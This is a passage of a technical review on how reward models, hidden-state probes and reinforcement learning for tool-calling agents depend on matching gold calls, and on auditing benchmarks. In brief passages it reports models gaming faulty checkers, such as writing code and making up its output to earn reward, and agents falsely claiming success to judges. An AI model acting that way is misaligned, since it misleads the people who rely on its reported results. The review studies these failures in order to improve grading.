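### From gold calls to training pairs

*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of reward models that IBM trained this way. The team built the training data in five steps.

1. They took requests, function descriptions and gold calls from public datasets.
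2. They replaced the names of functions and arguments with random strings, so that a model couldn't recite an answer it had seen in training.
3. They had 11 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, write a call for each request.
4. They compared each call with the gold call, discarded exact matches and kept everything else as incorrect.
5. They kept one incorrect call per request and paired it with the gold call.

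This produced 180,000 pairs. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score for call $y$ on request $x$, with $y_+$ the gold call and $y_-$ the other one. Training adjusts the model to raise

$$P(y_+ \succ y_-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-))}},$$

the probability it gives to the gold call being the better of the two. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so anything that separates gold calls from the rest can help. In IBM's data, every preferred call comes from a dataset and every rejected call from one of 11 models. A habit of the dataset's authors, such as always writing out optional arguments, is as useful for telling them apart as a real mistake.

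Agarwal and colleagues built their test set, FC-RewardBench, in much the same way. It has 1,500 requests from BFCL's single-turn tests, each with BFCL's gold call and a non-matching call from one of 25 models. They don't describe any human check of the incorrect calls in either set.

### How later projects made their labels

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained another family of reward models, also called ToolRM, in *One Model to Critique Them All*. Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) released 4.5 million pairs in *TOUMAII* for direct preference optimisation, which trains an agent on the pairs without a separate reward model. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 984 test items in *ToolPRMBench* for scoring single steps of a longer task.

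| Project | Preferred call | Rejected call | Filtering and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | the gold call | a model's call that differs from it | exact matches removed |
| Li, Tu and colleagues | a model's call that is closer to the gold call | a model's call that is further from it | requests removed if all five models matched fully, or none did |
| Pötzsch and colleagues | the gold call | a small model's call that scores lower on matching | gold calls with long free text removed, among others |
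| Li, Yao and colleagues | the gold action, or a language model's correction | a model's action | votes by three LLM judges, with people checking some split votes |

Li, Tu and colleagues give partial credit. When the function name is right, a call's score is the share of arguments that are identical to those in the gold call, ignoring case. In the invented restaurant booking from the first section, the gold call has four arguments. The call with the date written as "12 June 2026" and the call that books a table a week late would both score 0.75. If another model wrote the date as the gold call does, both would become rejected calls, and the labels would not distinguish between them.

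The filter removes some bad labels, because five fairly capable models will rarely all miss a gold call that is correct and written in the usual way. But it keeps requests where the models disagreed, and some of those disagreements are only about spelling.

Pötzsch and colleagues are the most open about what their labels mean. They write that the scores measure agreement with the reference and don't prove a call incorrect, and that some pairs may contain valid alternatives or errors in the reference. In one pair, two calls for a Bitcoin price differ only in the currency, which is "usd" in the gold call and "USD" in the rejected one. They defend this label by saying that the function's description uses "usd" and a case-sensitive service would refuse "USD". That may be true, but BFCL's checker and the score used by Li, Tu and colleagues both ignore case, so they would treat the two calls as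 equal.

They also removed 81,318 candidate pairs because the gold trajectory makes the rejected calls at a later turn. A preferred call can also fail. In one conversation, the gold call asks for the weather in "Lisbon", the tool replies that the city is unknown, and the next gold call uses "Lisboa".

Li, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold trajectory isn't the only valid one, so their sampling can mark a good action as rejected. To catch such cases, they had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judge whether the preferred action was strictly better. Human reviewers agreed with 96 of 100 randomly chosen results, which is the strongest evidence for label quality in the table. However, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also among the models ranked on the finished benchmark. Items stayed in partly because these two models agreed with the labels, so the filter probably raises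 their scores.

Instead of matching, people can label every step. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two experts independently mark each of 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps and settled the rest by discussion. The neutral mark covers reasonable exploration, such as trying a valid web address that turns out to be dead. A matcher would normally count such a step as a mismatch.

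These labels aren't completely independent of the gold answers, because the experts could consult the official solutions and three models' suggested labels. But the experts don't seem to have copied the suggestions, since their final labels agreed with each model's on only 67–72% of steps. Developers keep using matching because it produces much more data. Pötzsch and colleagues have about 530 times as many pairs as Fan and colleagues have labelled steps.

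### How many rejected calls are correct?

*Switchcraft*'s comparison of two checkers also gives a rough idea of how many rejected calls can be good. The table starts from the calls that BFCL's original checker rejected.

| Dataset | Rejected by the original checker | Accepted by the repaired checker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | about 373 | 67 | 18% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 269 | 53% |
| Hermes | about 3,600 | 2,531 | 70% |
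| xLAM-60K | about 49,590 | 39,302 | 79% |
| Glaive | about 46,940 | 37,277 | 79% |

These are only disagreements between two programs. Still, if someone had collected the xLAM-60K calls that the original checker marked incorrect, perhaps four out of five of those calls would have been correct.

The 79% should not be applied to IBM's reward models. Their single-turn requests come from APIGen, a collection that appears to be the same data as xLAM-60K, but Agarwal and colleagues don't say that they used BFCL's checker on it. A plain comparison of two calls would avoid that checker's crashes, but it would still reject a call that reorders a list or omits a default.

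The share also depends on which models write the calls. Let $p$ again be the share of correct calls and $a$ the false negative rate. If the matcher accepts no wrong calls, the share of good calls among the rejected ones is

$$\eta = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)}.$$

If we treat the repaired checker as correct, GPT-5.3-chat has $p \approx 0.87$ and $a \approx 0.033$ on BFCL, which gives the 18% in the table. A weak model with $p = 0.4$ and the same $a$ would have $\eta \approx 2\%$, because most of its rejected calls really are wrong.

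A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote 687 of the 1,500 calls labeled incorrect in FC-RewardBench, and most of those 687 are probably genuine mistakes. But 650 of the 1,500 are labeled incorrect for a wrong argument value and 78 for a missing optional argument, the two categories where a matcher is most likely to reject a good call. A few people could read all 728 within days.

Li, Tu and colleagues thought many of these incorrect calls were too easy to spot, so for their own test set, TRBench-BFCL, they used calls by seven strong models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That makes the test harder, but by the formula above it should also put more good calls on the rejected side.

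On one group of live BFCL requests, where the agent has several functions to choose from, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the labelled answer 55% of the time and OpenAI's o3 50% of the time. Guessing would score 25%, because a judge has to be right with the two calls in both orders. Li, Tu and colleagues see the low scores as a sign that even the best models have significant gaps. The scores could also be low partly because both calls are acceptable in some pairs, and the paper describes no human review that would rule this out.

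### Why more data doesn't remove this noise

Wrong labels do limited harm if they are random. Suppose that one call is better than another, but a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels for such pairs are flipped at random. With plenty of data, the difference in scores settles at

$$r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-) = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 10% of labels flipped, this is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The noise makes the reward model less confident, but the better call still gets the higher score as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. More data makes the estimate more precise.

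*Switchcraft* gives some evidence that a model can learn despite random variation in its labels. Its router learns from pass and fail verdicts. When each model ran 20 times on the same requests, 10% to 22% of the outcomes changed at least once. Training the router on the share of runs that passed, instead of on single verdicts, did not clearly improve it.

A matcher's mistakes don't cancel out in this way. If the gold calls in a dataset always use "15th June", then every "15 June" in the training data is on the rejected side. Because no pair has "15 June" on the preferred side, $\varepsilon$ is effectively zero in training, and the score difference keeps growing until something else in the training limits it. A million more pairs from the same source would increase the reward model's confidence that "15 June" is worse.

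A reward model's tendency to learn the reference's style matters more when the gold calls are consistent. Li, Tu and colleagues drew on seven datasets, which presumably format dates and names differently, so these habits partly cancel. IBM replaces function and argument names with random strings but leaves the argument values unchanged, and most differences in spelling occur in those values. Learning the reference's style can also be useful, for example when a service accepts only "usd". But the labels are the same whether the service requires a form or the annotator just liked it.

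Two projects report results consistent with this concern, though neither proves it. Li, Tu and colleagues first trained a model to predict the match score of a single call. The model reproduced the distribution of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls, so they switched to comparing pairs. Li, Yao and colleagues trained two scorers by ordinary fine-tuning, and performance fell by a relative 20.4% and 13.6% on benchmarks outside the training data. They suspect that the scorers relied on patterns specific to the training set. Those patterns could lie in how the set's gold calls are written or in the kinds of function it contains. A third scorer, trained with reinforcement learning on the same kind of labels, improved both inside and outside the training data.

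### Why the usual test set doesn't reveal the problem

Consider a test set of pairs made by matching. Let $u$ be the share of pairs in which both calls are correct, and $v$ the share in which the gold call is wrong and the rejected call is right. A perfect judge of correctness has no basis for choosing between two correct calls, so it gets half of those pairs "right" by chance, and it gets every pair with a wrong gold call "wrong". Its expected accuracy is

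$$1 - \frac{u}{2} - v.$$

With $u = 18\%$ and no wrong gold calls, a perfect judge would score 91%. A reward model that had also learned how the gold calls are written could score up to 100%, so anyone comparing the two scores would choose it over the perfect judge.

To test whether FC-RewardBench predicts anything useful, Agarwal and colleagues used 11 reward models to choose among 32 calls on five benchmarks. The resulting accuracy had an average correlation of 0.84 with the FC-RewardBench score. This correlation is strong, but they graded every benchmark except BFCL by exact match with the gold calls, so a preference for the reference's style would raise both the accuracy and the FC-RewardBench score. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) goes further by using one scoring function both to train agents and to test them. This keeps training and testing consistent, but an error in the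 function would never appear in the results.

BFCL's multi-turn tests are a better check because their grader runs the function calls. The table shows how much scores changed when IBM's largest reward model was used to choose among 32 attempts instead of taking the agent's single most likely answer.

| Agent | Single-turn, graded by matching | Multi-turn, graded by execution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +9.6 | +3.9 |
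| Qwen3-4B | +2.8 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.3 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| xLAM-2-1B | +6.5 | −0.9 |
| xLAM-2-3B | +1.8 | −1.1 |
| xLAM-2-8B | +3.4 | −5.4 |
| xLAM-2-32B | +0.9 | −2.0 |

All nine agents improved on the tests graded by matching. On the tests graded by running the calls, the five Qwen agents improved and the four xLAM agents got worse, although the paper describes the gains as consistent across benchmarks. The Qwen results suggest that the reward model learned a good deal about real correctness, since a preference for certain spellings would seldom help when the grader runs the calls. The xLAM results show that an agent can improve under matching and get worse under execution. Noisy labels could explain this, but the xLAM agents were also already strong on multi-turn tasks, so their most likely answer may have been hard to improve on.

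Li, Tu and colleagues also cite multi-turn results as evidence that their best model didn't just learn the matching rule. It went from 33.5% to 52.1% on pairs where execution, not matching, had identified the failed call. But the right answer in each pair is still BFCL's gold sequence, so a model that scored calls higher for looking like gold calls would improve here too.

Pötzsch and colleagues trained a small agent separately on samples of IBM's pairs and on samples of their own new pairs. Its overall BFCL score was 37.8% before training, and averaged 36.0% after training on IBM's pairs and 37.0% after training on the new pairs. These drops are hard to attribute to the labels. For example, the new pairs include no requests where the agent should decline to call a function, and the agent became noticeably worse at declining.

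A direct test would train the same reward model once on match labels and once on labels that people had corrected, then compare the two versions on tasks graded by execution or by people. Neither ToolRM paper reports such an experiment, nor do Pötzsch and colleagues, so the claim that these reward models learn the reference's style is an inference from how the labels were made. A smaller test, with no retraining, would take pairs of calls that do exactly the same thing, one written like the gold call and one not, and check whether a published reward model regularly scores the first higher.

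### Error detectors that read a model's hidden states

The same labels are also used to train a different kind of error detector, called a probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, in this case whether the call the model has just written is wrong. Running it takes very little computation, so an operator could use it to stop a bad call before it takes effect.

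Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained probes for three models on 2,411 calls each. Their definition of a hallucinated call includes choosing a function inappropriate for the request, but they labelled a call as hallucinated if the function name or the arguments, after some normalisation, didn't match the reference. The probes were right 73–86% of the time. Most of the tasks were calculations, whose arguments are largely numbers, so differences in wording probably caused fewer bad labels than they would for a calendar or search tool.

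*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 18 models, using 750 BFCL items per model. BFCL's AST checker supplied the labels for both training and testing. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen incorrect call a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Most models scored above 0.80 at most layers, and larger models did better.

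The ceiling from the previous section applies here too. If 18% of the calls labelled incorrect were actually correct, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.91. The test sets are also small. With 225 test items and a model that is right 85% of the time, there are only about 34 labelled errors, so a few wrong labels would noticeably change the measured AUROC.

Yeats and colleagues trained probes on some types of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as invented function names. Many of the probes still had an AUROC above 0.75. Spelling alone does not easily explain this result, because a probe that had learned only how BFCL writes its values would be unlikely to detect an invented function. The researchers conclude that the probes detect a general signal of incorrectness in the model.

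Another possibility is that the probes mostly detect uncertainty. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, compared probes with simple measures of how unsure a model was about the words in its tool call. On ordinary tasks, average uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80 across three models, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for the probes. The probes showed no advantage on these tasks, though the differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

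If these detectors measure uncertainty, match labels could make them look better than they are. A model may be unsure whether to write "15 June" or "15th June" even though either would work. Bhandari and Lingthep's labels also require the right number of calls in the right order, so they count an unsure agent's extra lookup as an error. When a detector flags one of these harmless calls, the published score counts the flag as a success, but an operator using the detector to block calls would see it as a false alarm.

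## What happens when matching supplies the reward in reinforcement learning?

A developer can also leave out the reward model and use the matcher to score the agent's calls during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. When the reward depends on matching a gold call, a fault in the comparison rule or the gold call directly changes what the agent learns to do.

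### How a match becomes a training signal

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same request several times, and training reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average and discourages the rest. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

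Suppose a model writes eight calls for one request. Five are correct, but only two match the gold call's spelling. Those two earn a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.73, while the other six earn 0 and an advantage of −0.58. Training then discourages the other three correct calls as strongly as the three wrong ones.

If the matcher rejects all five correct calls, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the request. It also learns nothing when all eight calls match. *PivotRL* (2026), a paper on an NVIDIA training method, reports that 71% of randomly chosen turns from τ²-bench and SWE-Bench (a test of software repair) gave no signal for one of these two reasons. Many of those turns were presumably just too easy or too hard.

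A wrong gold label can do more damage than wasting a group. In the restaurant booking example, suppose the gold call has 19 June instead of 12 June. Correct calls all earn 0, so nothing happens until one of the eight attempts repeats the annotator's mistake. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, because GRPO gives the most weight to rare successes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

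### Random errors scale the signal by J

With a false negative rate of $a$ and a false positive rate of $b$, a correct answer earns on average $J = 1-a-b$ more reward than a wrong one. The gap between two agents' scores shrinks by the same factor. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the part that correct and wrong answers share, so the learning signal is $J$ times what a perfect checker would give. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact if training only subtracts the average. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

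When $J$ is near zero, correct and wrong answers receive about the same reward, so the updates have no consistent direction. When $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers.

Random false negatives also leave more groups without a training signal. If a quarter of the model's calls are correct and the checker is perfect, the chance that no call in a group of eight earns a reward is $0.75^8 \approx 10\%$. If the checker accepts only half of the correct calls ($a = 0.5$), the chance rises to $0.875^8 \approx 34\%$.

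Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study in the review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, which leaves $J = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard maths test, compared with 75.9% after training on clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although learning should only be slower at $J = 0.4$. A maths-tuned Qwen model also gained 21.4 points on the same test when its rewards were completely random, so a Qwen model's gain under noisy rewards doesn't prove that it learned from the rewards.

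### The injected-noise experiment

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs, using 374 problems with three unit tests each. Each model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. A reply without a properly marked block of code earned −0.25. They corrupted the test results during training, then evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems using the true results.

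They injected errors by flipping single test results, all the results for one program, one test's results across all 16 programs, or every result for all 16 programs at once. They drew new errors each time a problem came up.

Most of the runs used the last method, flipping the whole group. Without noise, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.890 late in training, up from 0.487 before training. The late average was 0.884 with 20% of groups flipped, 0.870 with 30%, and 0.806 with 40%. At 50%, where $J = 0$, it fell to 0.355. The losses at moderate noise could be larger than they look, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better than without noise.

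In a separate experiment, they varied the two error rates independently. The table shows the best score each run reached.

| False negative rate | 5% false positives | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
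| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The best score was 0.899 with both rates at 15% and 0.781 with both at 50%. All runs used the same random seed, so small differences between cells mean little.

In the bottom-left cell, with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, the grading errors did almost no harm to training. This cell is the most relevant to training on matches, because matchers mostly make false negatives, but the result may not carry over because the errors in this experiment applied to whole groups. A false negative set the rewards of all 16 programs to zero, which erased the group's signal without discouraging any correct program. Training received 47.5% of groups intact, 2.5% inverted and 50% erased, so the model in effect trained on half the data, with 95% of those groups graded correctly. A matcher more often accepts some correct calls in a group and rejects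 others, as in the example with eight calls.

The 0.781 is also surprising, because the expected signal about correctness at that point is zero. Plesner and colleagues never corrupted the −0.25 penalty, so the model could still learn to finish its reply and mark its code properly. Taking the best score of a run also makes unstable training look better than it is. In the runs that flipped whole groups at a rate of 50%, the best scores averaged only 0.599.

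Errors within a group lower the score more than errors that flip the whole group. At a 10% error rate, flipping whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, compared with 0.900 without noise. Flipping the results of individual programs gave 0.864, and flipping individual test results gave 0.854, although each of those averages comes from only two runs.

The reassurance applies best to accidents that affect every attempt at a task, such as an hour-long tool server outage, and poorly to matching errors, which affect the same forms every time. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their injected errors don't represent a checker's persistent blind spots.

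They also replaced the unit tests with an LLM judge, whose errors do depend on what the model writes. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but they suggest that replacing a strict matcher with a small judge could make training worse.

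### Errors that recur on the same forms

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied recurring errors directly. They trained small models on sums with decimals and built checkers that made the same mistake whenever an answer had a particular feature.

One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The model stopped using the marker and reached about the same accuracy as with clean training, but took longer to get there. False positives did far more harm. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, the model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write code and then make up its output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

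This somewhat favors matching as a reward, because most matching errors are false negatives that an agent can learn to avoid. If the gold calls always use "15th June", the agent will learn to write dates that way, which does no harm if the calendar accepts the format.

Still, a model that learns to avoid false negatives can lose something that the reward doesn't measure. When a checker rejected every answer in English, the model switched to Chinese. An agent also can't avoid the errors if the gold calls follow no consistent format. In mathematics, checkers often reject correct answers for their notation. The review cites a study in which correcting those rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%, so the errors had lowered final accuracy as well as delaying learning.

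Wrong gold labels also lower accuracy when they match mistakes the model already tends to make. Another study in the review used a model's own wrong answers as labels. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Annotators' mistakes could have a similar effect if agents tend to make the same ones.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Gupta and Joshi found no training study of how checker errors affect agents on long tasks.

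### One recorded action, one valid alternative

*GUI-Libra* comes closest to addressing this question for agents that use screens. It calls a reward partly verifiable if a match shows that an action was valid but a mismatch doesn't show that it was invalid. A reward for matching one recorded action fits this definition if the recorded action is right.

The argument uses three possible actions on the lentil soup search screen from earlier: tapping the suggestion, which the recorded person did; pressing Enter, which would also have worked; and clearing the search box, which would have been a mistake. The numbers for the first two agents below come from the paper, and the third agent is invented.

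| Agent | Taps the suggestion | Presses Enter | Clears the box | Match score | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 90% |

Agent B matches the recording twice as often as agent A but takes valid actions much less often. The match score doesn't depend on how often an agent presses Enter, so agents B and C have the same score even though one makes five times as many mistakes as the other.

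In the simplest version of training agent A with the match as its reward, each update changes the log-weight of action $i$ by $\pi_i (r_i - m)$. Here $\pi_i$ is how often the agent picks the action, $r_i$ is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for the others, and $m$ is the match score.

| Updates | Taps the suggestion | Presses Enter | Clears the box | Valid actions | Valid if there is no suggestion to tap |
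|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 40% | 49% | 11% | 89% | 82% |
| 8 | 81% | 14% | 5% | 95% | 71% |

The update discourages pressing Enter more than clearing the box because the agent presses Enter more often. On the recorded screen, the agent ends up slightly better than it started, so match training would not by itself turn agent A into agent B. But when the app shows no suggestion, the agent now makes a valid choice 71% of the time instead of 88%, if its relative preference between the other two actions carries over.

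For a task of $H$ steps, the paper derives a lower limit on the success rate $S$:

$$S \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta).$$

$M$ is the match score, $\eta$ is how often the agent takes a valid action other than the recorded one, and $C$ measures how much the screens the agent visits differ from the recorded ones ($C = 1$ means no difference). If a task has eight steps and 97% of actions are valid, the limit is 76% when $C = 1$ and 52% when $C = 2$. The formula assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, which is unlikely in a real app. The formula is more useful for showing why $M$ can mislead, since training can change both $C$ and $\eta$ without anyone measuring them.

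### A gentler penalty, and the results in live apps

*GUI-Libra* keeps the match reward but makes training more cautious in two ways.

A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, in this case a model already trained to imitate recordings. Many recent training recipes leave this penalty out.

The other change weakens the negative advantages, which are the unreliable ones. Training multiplies them by

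$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,\hat p,\ 1),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that matched the recording. When few attempts match, the mismatches may include valid alternatives, so the penalty should be lighter. The published settings make this a small change. With groups of eight, the 4-billion-parameter model's penalty is lighter only when one or two attempts match. For the 7-billion-parameter model, $\kappa$ is negative, so the penalty is slightly lighter only when seven of the eight match, which is the reverse of the argument. In every model, a valid alternative still earns less than the recorded action.

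The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's results over the course of training. The middle columns give step accuracy on a cleaned version of AndroidControl, for one attempt and for the best of four. The last column gives success in AndroidWorld's live apps.

| Training | One attempt | Best of four | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.5% | 64.6% | 13.0% |
| Match reward, no KL penalty | 49.8% | 58.0% | 21.7% |
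| Match reward, KL penalty of 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 25.2% |
| Match reward, KL penalty of 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 20.0% |

The plain match reward raised success in live apps from 13.0% to 21.7%, so an agent can still learn a lot from a reward that ignores valid alternatives. Without the KL penalty, the model's single most likely choice improved, but its four attempts covered fewer of the recorded actions, as the best-of-four column shows.

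The evidence for the remedy is weaker. The researchers ran 115 AndroidWorld tasks, so the gain from 21.7% to 25.2% is four tasks. Adjusting the negative advantages raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 39.1% to 42.6%, also four tasks. On a set of web tasks, it raised the model's average over four runs from 22.2% to 24.4%. The complete recipe raised the four base models' AndroidWorld scores from 3.5% to 25.2%, 7.8% to 29.6%, 27.0% to 42.6% and 30.4% to 42.6%, but these increases include the gains from imitation.

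The KL penalty also seems to make offline scores more trustworthy. Across saved versions of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the correlation between step accuracy and live success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. As a control, the researchers trained models to locate a named button or field, a task with only one right answer, and training was stable without the penalty. That fits the argument about valid alternatives, although these tasks also have only one step, so mistakes can't accumulate.

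### Exact, partial and state-based rewards for tool calls

Developers of tool-calling models have tried several reward rules. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) gives a reward of 1 only if the function name and every argument match the gold call. *ToolRL* (2025) gives partial credit for the function name, argument names and argument values. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* also gives partial credit: 0.2 for a call that parses, another 0.3 for the right function name, and up to 0.5 more for the arguments. It subtracts 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the gold answer.

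These rules can produce different training signals for the restaurant booking. The example uses a hypothetical group of four calls and assumes that partial credit for arguments is the share that match. Each cell gives the reward and then the advantage.

| Call | Exact match | Partial credit | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the gold call | 1, +1.73 | 1, +0.83 | 1, +1 |
| Date written as "12 June 2026" | 0, −0.58 | 0.875, +0.44 | 1, +1 |
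| Booking a week late | 0, −0.58 | 0.875, +0.44 | 0, −1 |
| Wrong function | 0, −0.58 | 0.2, −1.71 | 0, −1 |

The exact rule discourages a correct booking. Partial credit avoids that in this group, but it reinforces a booking for the wrong week. If the group contained better calls, partial credit would discourage the wrong-week booking, but it would discourage the call with the rewritten date just as much. Checking the final state grades all four calls correctly, as long as the gold state is right and a working restaurant system is available.

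Papers disagree on which matching rule trains better models. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* reports that a simple pass-or-fail reward worked best in its comparisons. *MATCH* (2026) argues that this reward is too sparse, but also that loosely designed partial credit gives points for arguments attached to the wrong function. It therefore makes credit for the arguments depend on the function's name. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) used *ToolRL*-style partial credit to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the choice affects large models as well as laboratory experiments. None of these rewards distinguishes a correct date written differently from the reference from a wrong date.

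Rewards computed in a running environment often still depend partly on matching. *RC-GRPO* (2026) multiplies a check of the final state by a check that the agent carried out the expected actions. If the second check requires the gold calls themselves, an agent that reaches the right state through different calls gets no reward. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) runs the agent's calls in live environments and gives credit for calls that execute, but it also rewards argument values that match the gold values.

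A single reward at the end of a long task doesn't identify which steps helped, which is one reason to keep matching. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) adds a reward for each turn when training on τ-bench and describes how this can go wrong. Exact matches with a gold action kept an advantage of +1.22. Looser matches started at +0.11 but dropped to −0.11 once training added the result of the whole run, and the same adjustment discouraged lookups that the task required. The paper treats this as a fault to correct. The training tasks came from the original τ-bench, where Amazon's audit found wrong gold actions among the test tasks. If the training tasks have similar errors, some of the actions that training encouraged most were wrong.

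*PivotRL* makes the most direct comparison of strict and loose rewards. It places a model at turns from recorded tasks and rewards its next action. Before training, the model scored 44.4% on τ²-bench, and imitating the recordings raised this to 58.4%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for exactly reproducing the recorded action reached 57.3%, slightly worse than imitation on the same data. The full method reached 63.8%.

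That method differs from the exact-match version in two ways, so the reward alone doesn't account for the 6.5-point gap. It accepts any action that a checker considers equivalent to the recorded one, using a normalised comparison, a task-specific rule or a small LLM judge. It also trains only on difficult turns where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The paper reports that the full gain needed both changes. The exact-match baseline was also stricter than the rule in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, which parses the call before comparing it, so the two papers don't necessarily contradict each other.

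Models trained with the looser reward also kept their scores on unrelated subjects such as mathematics and science, while imitation lowered those scores by 9.5 points on average. On SWE-Bench Verified, however, imitation scored higher, with 37.4% against 32.7% for *PivotRL*.

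## How can a benchmark be audited and repaired?

An error in a benchmark's grading can carry over into rankings, reward models and trained agents, so the best place to fix it is the benchmark itself. The audits described so far each cover part of the following procedure:

1. Freeze the versions of the benchmark, the tools and the agents, and keep the full trajectory of every run.
2. Draw a random sample of runs that includes passes as well as failures.
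3. Have reviewers judge each run without seeing the official verdict.
4. Wherever a reviewer disagrees with the official verdict, decide whether the cause is a matching error, a label error or a task defect.
5. Repair the part at fault, which is the comparison rule, the gold label or the task.
6. Re-score every agent.
7. Publish each change and the reason for it.

### Keeping the evidence

Reviewers can only judge what the logs contain. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, saved the page, the action, its result, and screenshots from before and after every step. They also ranked the evidence, putting the state of the website first, followed by the screenshots, the results of the actions, the agent's final answer and, last, the agent's own notes. The notes can't override what happened on the site, so a reviewer is less likely to accept a false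 claim of success, a common mistake among LLM judges.

Vaghasiya and colleagues pinned the versions of the benchmark code, data and settings for each run, and stored their experts' verdicts separately from the official ones. If an auditor overwrites the official verdict, nobody can check later how often the grader was wrong.

### How many runs to read

If reviewers read $n$ randomly chosen runs and a share $p$ of the official verdicts is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

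$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the error rate is 15%, reading 150 runs gives a margin of about six percentage points either way, close to the interval Dong and colleagues reported for their 150 runs. Halving the margin requires roughly four times as many runs, or about 544 for a margin of three points. At the 10.8 minutes per task that Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed, reading 150 runs would take 27 hours and reading 544 would take about 98.

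A small benchmark needs fewer. If it has only $N$ tasks and the sample includes one run of each chosen task, the required number drops to

$$n' = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)/N}.$$

For 500 tasks, reading 261 runs is enough for the three-point margin and takes about 47 hours. For τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, reading one run of every task is simpler and would take nine hours. The result still applies only to the agents in the sample.

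Passes and failures usually have different error rates, so an auditor who samples equal numbers of each has to weight the results. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its tasks, and reviewers find that 4% of the passes and 30% of the failures are wrong. The overall error rate is $0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 9.2\%$, not the 17% that a plain average would give. Even if an auditor checks $n$ verdicts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 2% for 150 verdicts.

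### Why reading only failures misleads

Many auditors read only the tasks that strong models fail. This finds errors with little effort, but it gives no overall error rate and tends to inflate scores.

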